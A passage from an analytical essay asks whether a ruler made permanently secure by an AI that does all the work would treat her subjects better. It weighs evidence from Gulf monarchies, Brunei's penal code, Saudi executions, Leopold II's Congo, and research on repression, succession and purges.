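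Inequality between citizens and foreigners is much larger in the Gulf than in most rich countries, and the rulers could reduce it without much hardship. Enforcing fair contracts would cost a Gulf monarch far less than matching Gulf wages would cost the workers' home governments. Still, some inequality of this kind exists everywhere, and many migrants come to the Gulf because they can earn more there than at home. A ruler may also sincerely care more about his own nation than about recent arrivals.

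The politician's subjects would have even less leverage than these migrants. A construction company in Doha needs workers, and they may stop coming if conditions become bad enough. A ruler whose AI did all the work would lose nothing if her subjects stopped working. Whether she treated them like Qatari citizens or like Qatar's migrant labourers would depend on whom she regarded as her own people.

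### Brunei's penal code

Brunei's sultan, Hassanal Bolkiah, resembles the post-scarcity ruler more closely than most living people. He is extremely rich, has reigned since 1967 and faces few limits on his authority. According to *Brunei Darussalam*, a country record by the anti-death-penalty group Hands Off Cain, his Legislative Council met in 2004 for the first time in twenty years, with 21 members he had appointed.

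In 2013, after 46 years on the throne, Sultan Hassanal Bolkiah of Brunei introduced a new penal code based on Islamic law. Hands Off Cain's *Brunei* (2014) describes a plan to enforce it in stages. From 1 May 2014, people could face fines or prison for offences such as missing Friday prayers or becoming pregnant outside marriage. Amputation for theft was to follow later that year, and death by stoning for adultery and sodomy in late 2015. The code did not come fully into force until 3 April 2019.

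The foreign reaction was immediate, with George Clooney and Elton John among the best-known critics. In May 2019 the sultan announced that a moratorium on executions would also cover the new code, which The Express Tribune called a rare response to criticism. Amnesty International welcomed the announcement but objected that the punishments remained in law and courts could still impose them.

The Advocates for Human Rights' *Brunei* (2024), a submission to a United Nations review, reports that the code still includes mandatory stoning for many crimes and that the moratorium evidently remains in effect. Brunei has not executed anyone since 1957, and Hands Off Cain lists none for 2026.

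The sultan adopted the harshest law of his reign after he had been safe and rich for decades, which counts against the idea that long security makes a ruler more tolerant. He may have wanted to strengthen his religious authority, or he may have believed the law was right, in which case more security would not have changed his mind.

The moratorium is harder to interpret. Foreign protests may have restrained a ruler whom nobody at home could restrain, in which case a ruler who did not care about foreign opinion would have gone ahead with the executions. But Brunei already had a moratorium under its ordinary criminal code and had not executed anyone for more than sixty years. The sultan may never have intended to stone anyone, and the protests may only have made him say so publicly.

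The Sultan of Brunei's subjects still have reason to be afraid. The law there prescribes death for sex between men, and gay men's safety depends on the sultan's promise not to carry out executions, which he could withdraw. The post-scarcity ruler could make the same kind of promise and would have even less to stop her from breaking it.

### Saudi reforms and executions

Saudi Arabia has liberalized more visibly than Brunei. Since Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince in 2017, women have gained the right to drive, and the government has staged concerts and international sporting events. Norris lists five other Gulf monarchies that gave women the right to vote or to stand for office between 1999 and 2006: Qatar, Bahrain, Oman, Kuwait and the UAE. These changes improved people's lives, and the rulers could have refused them.

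But the crown prince seems to have had a practical reason. Ynet's *Saudi Arabia courts the West as executions reach record levels* (2025) links the country's opening to his aim of reducing its dependence on oil. When he announced his economic plan, Vision 2030, only about 10 per cent of government revenue came from sources other than oil. A country that wants tourists, foreign investors and more women in work has to relax some of its rules. On this interpretation, he liberalized because he expected the oil money to become less reliable, a reason that a ruler with permanent abundance would not have.

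Executions rose over the same period. Saudi Arabia executed an average of 71 people a year in the five years before King Salman, the prince's father, took the throne in 2015, according to Middle East Eye. Prothom Alo's *Death penalty in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports 149 executions in 2018 and 345 in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports at least 356 in 2025, the highest annual total since monitoring began. For scale, Arab News' *‘Staggering’ Iran toll drives up global executions* (2026) reports that Amnesty International confirmed at least 2,707 executions worldwide in 2025, 2,159 of them in Iran.

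Executions rose even though, according to Newsbomb's Greek report *Ρεκόρ εκτελέσεων στη Σαουδική Αραβία*, the crown prince said in 2018 that he intended to reduce them greatly. The kingdom stopped executing people for drug offences for a time, but resumed in November 2022.

By mid-November 2026, Saudi Arabia had executed 211 people that year, according to an AFP count in The New Arab's *Saudi Arabia executes two men convicted of 'terrorist' offences*. At that rate the total for the year would be about 240, well below the totals for the two previous years but more than three times the annual average before 2015.

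Most of the people executed, including most of the foreigners, were convicted of drug offences. Of the 356 people executed in 2025, 240 were convicted of nonlethal drug offences, and 188 of those were foreign nationals. The courts had convicted 98 people of offences involving only hashish. In the 2026 count, foreigners made up 90 of the 126 people executed for drug trafficking but only 21 of the other 85.

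Foreigners are a minority of Saudi Arabia's population, so these figures are consistent with the state valuing their lives less, but they do not prove it. Smuggling across borders naturally involves foreigners, and the courts executed many Saudis for the same crimes. The kingdom says that the death penalty is necessary for public order and that it executes people only after they have exhausted their appeals. Human rights groups dispute that the trials are fair and allege that interrogators have tortured defendants into confessing.

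Saudi courts also punish people for how they live, despite the new social freedoms. UA.News' *Saudi Arabia’s execution count in 2026 reaches 211* (2026) reports that a court sentenced a Kenyan domestic worker to 100 lashes for having a child outside marriage.

Saudi Arabia's new social freedoms do not extend to politics. In June 2025 the authorities executed Turki al-Jasser, a journalist known for exposing corruption in the royal family. They have also executed several men over protests that took place when the men were under 18. This combination makes sense because the crown prince loses no power by letting people go to concerts, but he might if he let journalists investigate his relatives. Similarly, Alexander and colleagues found only a weak connection between accepting sexual freedom and wanting people to have a say in government.

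### Rich rulers who are not secure

Defenders of the optimistic view can object that none of these men is secure. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Qatar's crown prince deposed his father in 1995, and Mohammed bin Salman became heir by displacing a cousin. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran and the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, attacked Saudi Arabia. Houthi attacks killed or injured dozens of people, and the kingdom had to cancel or postpone summits and sporting events, according to Último Segundo's *Execuções, chibatadas, perseguição* (2026).

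This objection is partly right. If a ruler executes a journalist because he fears for his family's hold on power, we cannot conclude that he would do the same without that fear. Such cases show that wealth is not enough to make a ruler benevolent, but they are little evidence about whether security improves a ruler's conduct, because these rulers were never secure.

But fear does not explain everything these rulers have done. Hashish couriers and domestic workers with babies do not threaten the Saudi throne. Two-thirds of Saudi executions in 2025 were for nonlethal drug offences, so making the crown prince completely safe would not obviously have prevented most of that year's executions. He might still think severe punishment is the right way to deal with drugs, or give little thought to the people punished.

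Saudi executions also do not closely follow the outside threat. ALQST, a Saudi human rights organization, believes the authorities have used the war to intensify repression, but Neil Quilliam of the British think tank Chatham House warns that a causal link is hard to prove. According to Prothom Alo, Saudi Arabia executed 108 people in the first half of 2026, when it came under attack, compared with 180 in the first half of 2025. Executions for terrorism also fell, from 40 in the whole of 2025 to 17 by mid-November. The pace has risen since June, and a few months of figures are not enough to settle the question.

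The objection applies least to Brunei. Its sultan has faced no foreign war or serious rival in recent decades, yet he still introduced stoning as a punishment. He is only one example, and his religion and upbringing may explain the decision better than his position does. But any post-scarcity ruler would also come to power with existing beliefs.

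## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

The Gulf monarchs differ in religion, upbringing and wealth, so it is hard to tell how much of their conduct comes from their position. Leopold II, who also came up in the 2026 debate over Herd's claim, allows a closer comparison because he ruled two countries at once. He was constitutional king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he was the owner and absolute ruler of the Congo Free State (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), which he never visited.

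Leopold fits Inglehart's theory better than a politician who becomes secure at fifty, because he grew up rich and knew he would inherit the throne. But he was not free of fear. According to *Léopold II, roi des Belges et souverain du Congo* (2021), the Netherlands still threatened Belgium when he was born, and as king he never trusted the larger powers to respect Belgium's neutrality.

### The king in Belgium

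In *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (2007), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita credits Leopold with a good record in Belgium. The king backed a large public works programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment. He supported an 1889 law that barred children under twelve from employment and limited older children to twelve hours a day. He also favoured giving all men the vote when few countries did. Even a generally hostile biographer described his attitude to social questions as benevolent paternalism.

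Leopold does not deserve all the credit for Belgium's reforms, because he needed ministers to countersign his decisions and a parliament to pass laws. He spent decades trying to replace the military draft lottery with wider conscription, and the law passed only a few hours before he died. He also proposed a royal power to call referendums, which would have let him appeal directly to voters, but parliament refused. The reforms therefore show what the king and the politicians could agree on, which may differ from what he would have done alone.

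### Rubber quotas and hostages

In the Congo, Leopold could rule without parliament's approval. In 1891 and 1892 he declared that his state owned all land that local people were not cultivating and everything that grew on it. He then gave private companies the exclusive right to collect rubber in large areas. The two largest, Abir and Anversoise, received their concessions in 1892, soon after the invention of the pneumatic tyre had increased demand for rubber. Leopold held a majority stake in both.

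Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, describe how the companies operated. Each man had to deliver about four kilograms of dried rubber from wild vines every two weeks. In one area, men spent about ten days of every fortnight in the forest collecting it. European agents, who earned more when output rose, kept 25 to 80 riflemen at each collection post and placed another 65 to 100 armed sentries in nearby villages.

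If a man brought too little, the sentries might whip him, hold his family hostage until he made up the difference, or kill him. They also imprisoned chiefs whose villages fell short, 44 of them around a single post in July 1902. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it. Witnesses described sentries cutting hands from people who were still alive.

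Most victims of Leopold's agents were villagers who resisted forced labour, though the agents often called them rebels. The main motive for the violence was profit. Making Leopold safer would not have removed that motive, because he already had little to fear from the villagers.

### Disputed losses and lasting damage

Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. The Fandom wiki article *Leopold II of Belgium* gives a range of two to fifteen million deaths and cites the historians Louis and Stengers, who called population figures for the start of Leopold's rule "wild guesses".

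*Conclusions générales*, the final chapter of a doctoral thesis on Leopold's government of the Congo, argues that demographic research rules out a loss of 10 million people under his rule. Its most likely estimate is a population of 10 to 15 million in 1885, compared with about 10 million in 1930. It puts the deficit at 5 million, but that is the top of the range these figures imply. If the population was 10 million in 1885, there was no net fall.

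A fall in population also differs from the number of deaths, because fewer births lower the population too and later births can hide earlier deaths. Venereal disease reduced births in the central Congo for almost eighty years. Hunger and sleeping sickness also killed people, and forced labour made both worse by keeping men from their fields. The scale of the loss is therefore uncertain, but Leopold's own commission of inquiry confirmed the abuses in 1905.

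Abir and Anversoise left in 1906, but Lowes and Montero found that their concessions still had effects a century later. The concession borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages just inside and just outside were probably similar beforehand. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside the old borders were 26 per cent less wealthy than those just outside and had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, against an average of about five. Women and children were also shorter for their age. The gap was not closing among younger people. Herd gives his ruler decades or centuries to improve, but her subjects' descendants could still be suffering from what she did in her first fourteen years long after she had changed.

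Lowes and Montero also surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town at the edge of the former Anversoise concession. People whose families came from inside the concession were more trusting and more willing to share money than those whose families came from outside. If insecurity made people less trusting, we would expect the opposite. Lowes and Montero suggest that people came to rely on each other because the companies had killed or replaced uncooperative chiefs, and the remaining chiefs could no longer protect anyone.

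### Whom a ruler has to keep happy

Bueno de Mesquita explains the difference between Leopold's two governments with selectorate theory, which holds that rulers serve the people who keep them in office. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the rewards of power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

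Suppose a ruler can either divide 10 million francs among his supporters or spend it on a railway worth 20 francs to each person in the country. If he needs 100 supporters, each can have 100,000 francs and will prefer the money, but if he needs a million, each would get only 10 francs and will prefer the railway. In *Dateline Congo*, a popular version of his argument, Bueno de Mesquita writes that the difference depends on "how many people a leader has to keep happy".

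A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also loyal, because a rival may not need a member who defects to him. The ruler can therefore keep his supporters with only part of his revenue and spend the rest as he likes.

In Belgium, Leopold depended on a government that answered to voters, but in the Congo he depended on company agents and soldiers who earned a living or grew rich from rubber. The people who collected the rubber had no say in whether he stayed in power, and he spent almost nothing on them.

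Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the ruler of the Congo was closer to the real Leopold, since nobody there restrained him. But Leopold had less control than this suggests. According to *Conclusions générales*, his senior officials in Brussels sometimes opposed him, and district officers in the Congo largely ran their own territories. Some officers built a system of terror, while others with the same freedom found that cooperating with local people benefited both sides. The officers' character evidently made a difference, even if the bonuses and quotas encouraged the worst of them.

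A post-scarcity ruler would need no supporters and could spend everything as she liked. Selectorate theory is of very little help in predicting what she would do, because it assumes rulers want to stay in power and control resources, and she has already achieved both. Bueno de Mesquita allows that such a ruler might do good works if civic-minded, but he thinks few autocrats are. He adds that those who do want to help often have bad ideas, as Mao did with the Great Leap Forward.

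### Whether money made Leopold gentler

Leopold was short of money before the rubber boom, so his reign offers a rough test of whether coercion eases when a ruler's finances improve. He put about 40 million francs into the Congo, out of a private fortune of at most about 50 million. The table follows the chronology in *Conclusions générales*, except for the exhaustion of the rubber, which comes from Lowes and Montero.

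| Years | Money | Coercion and reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1885–1891 | Failed bond issues and growing debt | The state broadly kept its treaty promises |
| 1892–1897 | Rubber became the main source of revenue | Forced collection spread, and a scandal broke in 1895 |
| 1898–1900 | Profits began to add to the king's fortune | Abuses declined in state-run areas but continued in the concessions |
| 1901–1904 | The concession companies' profits fell | Reform stalled, and a British consul reported on Abir's abuses |
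| 1905–1908 | Rubber supplies in the upper Congo were nearly exhausted | An inquiry confirmed the abuses, and Belgium took over |

Debt helps to explain why the coercion began, but there is much less evidence that profit eased it. The improvement in state-run areas came after the scandal of 1895 led to repeated inspections. Leopold, who wanted to protect his reputation as a philanthropist, intervened with a royal letter in 1897 and demanded a "model state" in 1899–1900, and the courts began to prosecute some of the worst officers. But the concession companies, in which he had a large financial interest, continued much as before.

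When their profits fell in 1901, he did not complete the reforms. This suggests that income affected how much reform he would accept, although by then he no longer needed the money to avoid ruin. Profits rose for only a few years, and the state's archives have been destroyed, so we cannot be sure what he would have done if the boom had continued.

Leopold spent much of the Congo money on buildings. The Brussels Times' *Confronting Leopold's ghost* lists railway stations, hotels, law courts, museums and a villa near Nice among his projects. *Léopold II, roi des Belges et souverain du Congo* says he created or preserved more than 7,000 hectares of green space in Belgium, though Congo money did not pay for all of it.

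*Conclusions générales* estimates that 90 to 110 million francs passed through the king's hands. It argues that he wanted to make Belgium grander and to give later kings an independent income, not to enrich himself personally. He placed much of his wealth in institutions that his daughters could not inherit. Bueno de Mesquita thinks he ruled the Congo to make himself and his backers rich, but the rubber collectors suffered whichever motive he had.

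Leopold may have had all the food, clothes and houses he wanted, but his plans kept growing. As a young man he had imagined a Belgian empire on five continents. In 1892, when he already ruled the Congo, he was still talking about China and the colonies of declining European powers. Around 1900 he took little interest in the Congo's affairs beyond its revenue and his attempt to expand towards the Nile.

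His generosity to Belgium fits the idea that even a slight concern for others is enough to make someone generous when giving costs them little. By 1898 he could also have lowered the rubber quotas, though this might have meant building fewer monuments. He did not, which suggests that he gave very little weight to the welfare of the people who collected the rubber.

He did not seem to grow kinder with age, either. The Belgian diplomat Pierre Orts wrote in his memoirs that Leopold's noble early ambitions for the Congo gave way to a preoccupation with getting as much money out of it as possible. The thesis describes the ageing king as rigid and somewhat misanthropic. He denied the abuses several times and blamed the campaign against him on British envy.

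### Race and distance

Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, but his subjects differed in several ways. The Congolese had no vote, and they were also black, foreign to him and thousands of kilometres away. Any of these differences might explain why he treated them worse.

To test the racial explanation, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who ruled from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu also depended on a small group of supporters, stole public money and had many people killed and tortured. His rule shows that a dictator can treat people of his own race terribly, but not that race was unimportant to Leopold or his agents. *Conclusions générales* says that Europeans' racism and sense of superiority made brutality easier.

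Lowes and Montero note that France, Britain, Germany and Portugal also granted concessions to private companies in Africa, and that violence was common in those concessions too. The French and British governments answered to voters, but the Africans who worked for the companies were not among those voters. A government's accountability to one group gives only limited protection to another, especially if the first group looks down on the second.

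Distance explains the early abuses better than the later ones. *Léopold II, roi des Belges et souverain du Congo* points out that news travelled slowly and that there were only about three thousand Europeans in the territory by 1908. Leopold sometimes learned of atrocities from *The Times* of London. He never ordered them, according to the same article, and he told officials to stop them. But after 1895 he received repeated warnings, and he kept a system in which people were rewarded for delivering rubber and were rarely asked how they had obtained it.

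### Accountability or extraction

Accountability could explain Leopold's conduct, since he behaved differently in Belgium, where others could stop him, and the Congo improved when outsiders gained influence over it. Exposure of the abuses led to inspections, prosecutions and finally the Belgian takeover. Bueno de Mesquita considers Belgian rule a significant improvement, although Lowes and Montero record that forced labour and compulsory cash crops continued under it. If accountability made the difference, the post-scarcity ruler is a worrying prospect, because no parliament or foreign campaign could take her country away from her.

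A more hopeful interpretation is that the abuse served extraction. The worst violence took place in the rubber regions, which covered only about a quarter of the Congo. The violence spread after rubber became the state's priority in 1892, and the companies Abir and Anversoise left once they had nearly exhausted the supply. *Conclusions générales* also argues that the state never set out to exterminate the population. A ruler whose machines could make rubber would have no reason to hold women hostage until their husbands brought some.

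These explanations are compatible. Leopold's demand for rubber gave his agents a reason to use violence, and the lack of accountability allowed it to continue. If machines had made his rubber, he could have left the villagers alone, and they would have been much better off because they had their own fields. Subjects who relied on a ruler's machines for food might not survive being left alone.

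## Whether dictators repress less when they are safer

Leopold's agents terrorized villagers to get rubber, but most political scientists who study state violence see it mainly as a way of holding on to power. If they are right, a ruler nobody could overthrow would have little use for violence.

### Threats and repression

In *Conflict Processes and Courts*, Ritter (2010) defines repression as coercion that reduces people's will or capacity to influence politics. A government may torture one organizer to frighten others, or ban meetings so that people who are still willing to organize cannot. In *Licensing Repression*, Davenport (2015) writes that scholars generally depict state authorities as protectors of the status quo. Governments respond to threats with coercion so regularly that he has called the pattern the "law of coercive responsiveness".

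*Repression, political threats, and survival under autocracy* reports that coercion makes dictators more likely to stay in power. A ruler who could not lose power would gain nothing from this effect.

Governments, however, seem to turn to terror mainly against armed enemies, though police may still beat or arrest marchers. *The Use of Repression as Response to Domestic Dissent* examined outbreaks of state terror in 149 countries between 1977 and 2002. Of the kinds of dissent it compared, including demonstrations, strikes and riots, only guerrilla warfare seemed to make an outbreak more likely. The post-scarcity ruler would have no armed enemies who could hurt her.

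Researchers agree about the link between threat and repression partly because of how they define repression. Ritter defines it as having a political purpose, so Leopold's hostage-taking for rubber would not clearly count. *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) also describes a broader category, personal integrity rights, which include freedom from torture, "disappearance" and mass killing. A government can violate these rights for any reason. Evidence that repression follows threats therefore explains why rulers attack their opponents, but does not show whether safe rulers would leave everyone else alone.

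### Job security and abuse

Young (2009), in *State Capacity, Democracy, and the Violation of Personal Integrity Rights*, tested whether leaders who are safe in office commit fewer abuses. He estimated each leader's risk of losing office each year and compared it with two scales of abuse, which begin in 1976 and 1981. Leaders at greater risk violated rights more in all his linear regressions, but several results in his logit models, which are designed for categorical outcomes, were too weak to distinguish from chance. Violence by dissidents predicted abuse more consistently than a leader's insecurity did.

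Ritter treated the start of a conflict and its severity as separate questions. Her 1,847 observations cover both democracies and dictatorships from 1990 to 2004. She measured leaders' security with a 0 to 12 rating of government stability, which combines the government's unity, its strength in the legislature and its popularity. The predicted chance of repression, dissent or both was nearly 0.9 for the least stable governments and just under 0.7 for the most stable. But once a conflict had begun, the most stable governments repressed almost 10 per cent more severely. Ritter likens this to the difference between censorship and calling out police or soldiers to control a crowd.

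A rough calculation suggests that the lower chance of conflict under stable governments outweighs their more severe repression. If we set the severity of repression under the least stable government at 100 and multiply it by the 0.9 chance of a conflict, we get 90. For the most stable government, the same calculation gives 110 × 0.7, or 77. On average, people under the most stable governments would experience about 14 per cent less repression, which is a small improvement for a move across the whole scale.

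Ritter argues that strong leaders repress more severely because they can spend more on winning. A weak president who sends the army against every march uses up money that he needs to keep his supporters loyal. Protesters expect a strong leader to spend more, so those who still challenge him tend to use severe methods themselves. A post-scarcity ruler would have no such limit on her spending, so on this reasoning conflicts might be very rare in her country, but only her own wishes would limit what she did in one.

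Ritter's figures are limited evidence for several reasons. Her model has only three main predictors, and neither democracy nor national income is among them, so stable governments may be milder for reasons unrelated to their leaders' safety. The 0.9 and 0.7 also include conflicts that dissidents began. And because the stability rating includes popularity, many of her safe leaders were safe because people liked them. They could have lost that safety by behaving badly, whereas the post-scarcity ruler would stay safe however much people hated her.

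Ritter also found, to her surprise, that conflict was more likely where corruption was higher. She had used corruption as a sign that a government could repress easily, and she expected easy repression to make conflict less likely by discouraging protest. She suggests that governments may also start conflicts when conditions favour them. Corruption is a crude measure, as she accepts. But if Ritter is right, the politician with her AI would have both safety, which makes a government less inclined to start a conflict, and an easy means of coercion, which makes it more inclined to.

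### Safety that repression produced

Suppose a general seizes power and spends five years jailing or killing everyone who might organize against him. By the sixth year, hardly anyone is left to arrest. The earlier killings have made him secure, and his subjects stay quiet because they remember them. A researcher whose data begin in that year will record a secure leader and few new abuses, and may wrongly conclude that security made him mild.

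Zhukov (2023) argues that a government which defeats its challengers through repression has to keep the same policies afterwards. Coercion may kill fewer people as the population becomes less free. But if the government dismantles its police state, or signs a human rights treaty that restricts it, a new challenger may take advantage. A scale based on killings and torture would show an improvement in such a country, although people there might still be afraid to speak.

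Abuse can also make a leader less safe. If a president's soldiers massacre a village and the survivors join a rebellion, his risk of losing office rises. This may explain some of the link Young found between insecurity and abuse, and to that extent making leaders safer would not reduce abuse.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010) report that the autocrats who join human rights treaties are the worst abusers and stay in office longer than those who do not join. This fits poorly with Young's conclusion, although some of these autocrats may have lasted so long because they were brutal.

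### Succession rules in European monarchies

A better test would use rulers who became safer for reasons largely unrelated to how they treated people. Europe's succession laws come closer to this than most evidence does, because many kings inherited the law along with the throne.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 in *Delivering Stability*. A king without an heir could not assure his nobles that anyone would reward their loyalty after his death, so they had reason to plan for a struggle over the throne. If he named an heir, he created a powerful man who would gain from his death. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, reduced both dangers. The nobles knew who would come next, and a son was usually young enough to wait. Under agnatic seniority, the king's eldest brother inherited, and a brother only a few years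 younger might never rule unless he acted against the king.

| Who inherited | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Winner of an election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother (agnatic seniority) | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

The depositions include murders by domestic enemies and deaths in civil wars. If we divide the share of kings who were deposed by the average length of a reign, a king under primogeniture had about a one in 135 chance of losing his throne in any year, compared with one in 25 for an elected king and one in 16 where brothers inherited. Some of this difference arose because primogeniture spread as murders of kings were becoming rarer everywhere. But Kokkonen and Sundell allowed for trends over time and also compared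 monarchs of the same state under different succession rules, and they conclude that primogeniture made kings substantially safer.

Kokkonen and Sundell counted depositions but did not count hangings or confiscations, so their data cannot show whether safer kings ruled more mildly. They cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that an autocrat who cannot trust the elite has little incentive to make long-term investments. A secure king might therefore build roads and courts because he expected to collect taxes from a richer country later. This would help his subjects even if he did not care about them, but a ruler who did not need taxes would lack this incentive.

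Ordinary people did benefit from the greater peace. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) explains that a king's health mattered even to people who never saw him, because his death could bring civil or international war. Opalo's *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* summarizes research on 28 states over 800 years, which found that wars of succession declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports a similar pattern in 27 monarchies, along with fewer coups. These wars became rarer because rivals had less to fight over, which did not require kings to become kinder.

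China could provide a further test. Wang (2018) found that Chinese emperors stayed in power longer than European monarchs, partly because Chinese marriage and inheritance customs gave them more male heirs, which reduced palace coups. If security makes rulers mild, emperors with several sons should have punished people less harshly than emperors with none, at least when other conditions were similar. Wang's results concern how long rulers survived, so they don't test this prediction.

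### Purges when coups are unlikely

Many dictators have more to fear from their own officers than from the public. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) found that dictators are more likely to purge the army when a coup seems unlikely.

Her explanation is that officers who expect to lose their posts may strike first. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf. Within 17 hours the army had seized the key state buildings and arrested Sharif. A leader in real danger therefore does better to leave his generals alone until they are too weak to respond.

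Sudduth sets this out in a model with two periods. Let p₁ be the probability that a coup would succeed now, and p₂ the probability that it would succeed later if the dictator left the officers alone. A purge of size c reduces the later probability to p₂ / (1 + c). The officers will put up with the purge as long as

p₂ / (1 + c) ≥ p₁.

Suppose a coup would have a 10 per cent chance of success now and a 40 per cent chance later. The dictator can carry out a purge that reduces the later chance to as low as 10 per cent, and the officers would gain nothing by acting immediately. But if a coup already had a 40 per cent chance today, any purge would make today their best opportunity, so he would not risk one.

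The purge is worthwhile only because the dictator expects his officers to recover. If p₁ and p₂ were both zero, a purge would leave him worse off. Sudduth's theory is therefore consistent with the idea that rulers repress because they are afraid, since her dictators are safe for the moment but afraid of what comes later. The theory implies that a permanently secure ruler would have no reason to purge anyone, but that one who had just won power, and was not sure it would last, might purge a great many people. The politician's subjects might therefore be in most danger in the years just after she gained control of her AI.

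To test the theory, Sudduth collected reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted a purge when a leader dismissed, replaced or demoted officers to weaken potential rivals. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Leaders purged more often, and removed higher-ranking officers, when the risk of a coup was lower than usual for their country. Dictators who had come to power in a coup had a lower risk than other dictators of being overthrown in another coup during their first few years, and were more likely to purge early in their rule.

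Gaafar Nimeiry of Sudan was one such leader. A few months after his 1969 coup, he dismissed three of the officers who had put him in power. One of them, Major el Atta, organized a coup in response, but too few soldiers joined him. Nimeiry's forces captured and executed the plotters.

Sudduth had to estimate the risk of a coup from a statistical model and judge leaders' motives largely from news reports. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers can easily confuse purges with routine reshuffles. Losing a command is far less serious than torture, and Sudduth notes that dictators rarely kill large numbers of their elites. Her results are better evidence of how leaders treat rivals than of how they treat ordinary citizens.

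Other research supports the idea that purges are about power. Goldring and Matthews (2021) found in *To Purge or Not to Purge* that dictators are more likely to purge members of the regime's first generation, who have more power and better connections than those who join later. A ruler who purged only out of dislike would have less reason to single out this group.

In Sudduth's model, the officers' ability to hit back also protects them. A completely secure ruler would no longer need to attack such people, but she could attack them for some other reason without putting herself in danger.

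### Stalin after his rivals had lost

Most of the deaths for which Joseph Stalin is known came after he had beaten his rivals for the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party. He had done so by the end of 1929, when Leon Trotsky was in exile and Nikolai Bukharin had lost his seat in the Politburo, the party's highest body.

The first great wave of repression came from collectivization. The state took over peasants' farms, deported those it classed as rich, and kept collecting grain while people starved. The famine of 1932–33 killed millions. Young mentions collectivization in a footnote as an example of repression used as a policy tool, a motive he does not test. Many peasants did resist, but mostly because the state was taking their land and animals. Making Stalin safer would not have removed his reason for taking them. His victory in the party probably made things worse, because Bukharin,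 who had opposed forced collectivization, could no longer slow it down.

The Great Terror of 1937–38 is harder to classify. Soviet records list about 680,000 executions in those two years, and Moscow gave the police in each region a quota of people to shoot. Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that the victims included 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Few of these people had openly opposed Stalin, and many owed their careers to him.

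Sudduth's theory fits part of this, since Stalin attacked the party elite when it was too weak to remove him, and he may have wanted to make sure it never recovered. Decades later, his colleague Vyacheslav Molotov defended the terror by saying that it had removed a possible fifth column before the war with Germany. If Stalin believed this, he meant the killings to be defensive, even though most of the victims had plotted nothing. But neither account explains why he needed to kill so many people who had no influence.

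Stalin did not relax as his rule went on. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, by Goldring and Matthews, describes him and Saddam Hussein as long-ruling dictators who purged frequently. In January 1953, after almost 25 years without a serious rival, Stalin was still pursuing supposed plotters. That month the Soviet press announced that a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, had conspired to murder Soviet leaders. Stalin died in March, and his successors soon admitted that the case was false.

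### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe attributed such suspicion to what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more harshly a ruler punishes disloyalty, the more carefully people hide it, and the less he can learn about who really supports him.

A ruler can't judge a minister's loyalty by his applause, because a minister who was planning to poison him would applaud too. If the ruler arrests one minister for clapping without enthusiasm, the others will clap harder and he will know even less. Sudduth describes the same problem among officers, who hide their opposition for fear of retaliation and so can't tell how many others would join a coup. Their silence makes a coup harder to organize, but it also leaves the dictator unsure whom to fear.

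His suspicions may be reasonable, because a dictator who has won every political struggle can still have good reason to fear his bodyguards. According to research on autocracies from 1946 to 2010, summarized by PoliSciData, rivals of a leader who still shares power use coups to replace him and keep the regime. Once he holds nearly all the power, even a well-coordinated coup is too risky, and they rely more on assassination.

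The post-scarcity ruler could not be overthrown even if all her subjects hated her, so their true opinions would no longer affect her safety. She might take years to believe this, since a long calm could also mean that plotters were waiting.

But real security would also let her escape the dilemma in a way that ordinary dictators can't. If she stopped punishing critics, they would begin to speak openly, and she could learn who disliked her and why. Doing this would have been dangerous for Stalin because it would have let his opponents find each other. A ruler who could not fall would lose nothing by trying it, as long as she was willing to listen to the criticism.

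### Motives that safety would not remove

Much of the theory of repression gives little guidance about a ruler whom nobody can remove. *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* points out that many researchers assume that dissidents threaten the leader's survival. Their models predict that without such a threat, much of what dictators do would stop. A ruler would have no reason to jail organizers for fear of a revolution, or to kill a cousin because he had a claim to the throne. For many people living under dictatorships today, this would be the most important change in their lives.

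Security would not remove disagreements about policy. In Ritter's model, a government represses partly to stay in office and partly to get its way on a disputed policy. Machines could end many of these disputes, as with Leopold's rubber. Stalin might not have needed collectivization if he could have produced food and built factories without the peasants.

But some policies, such as the Sultan of Brunei's penal code, are about how people live. If a ruler wants her subjects to pray, to marry as she thinks proper or to believe in her doctrine, no machine can do it for them.

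Ideology can also make harmless people seem dangerous. Young's other example of repression as a policy tool is Hitler's murder of the Jews. Nazi propaganda falsely described Jews as a mortal threat to Germany, so no increase in Germany's actual security would have refuted it. A ruler with such beliefs might still think she was defending herself, or might want to destroy a group whether or not she feared it.

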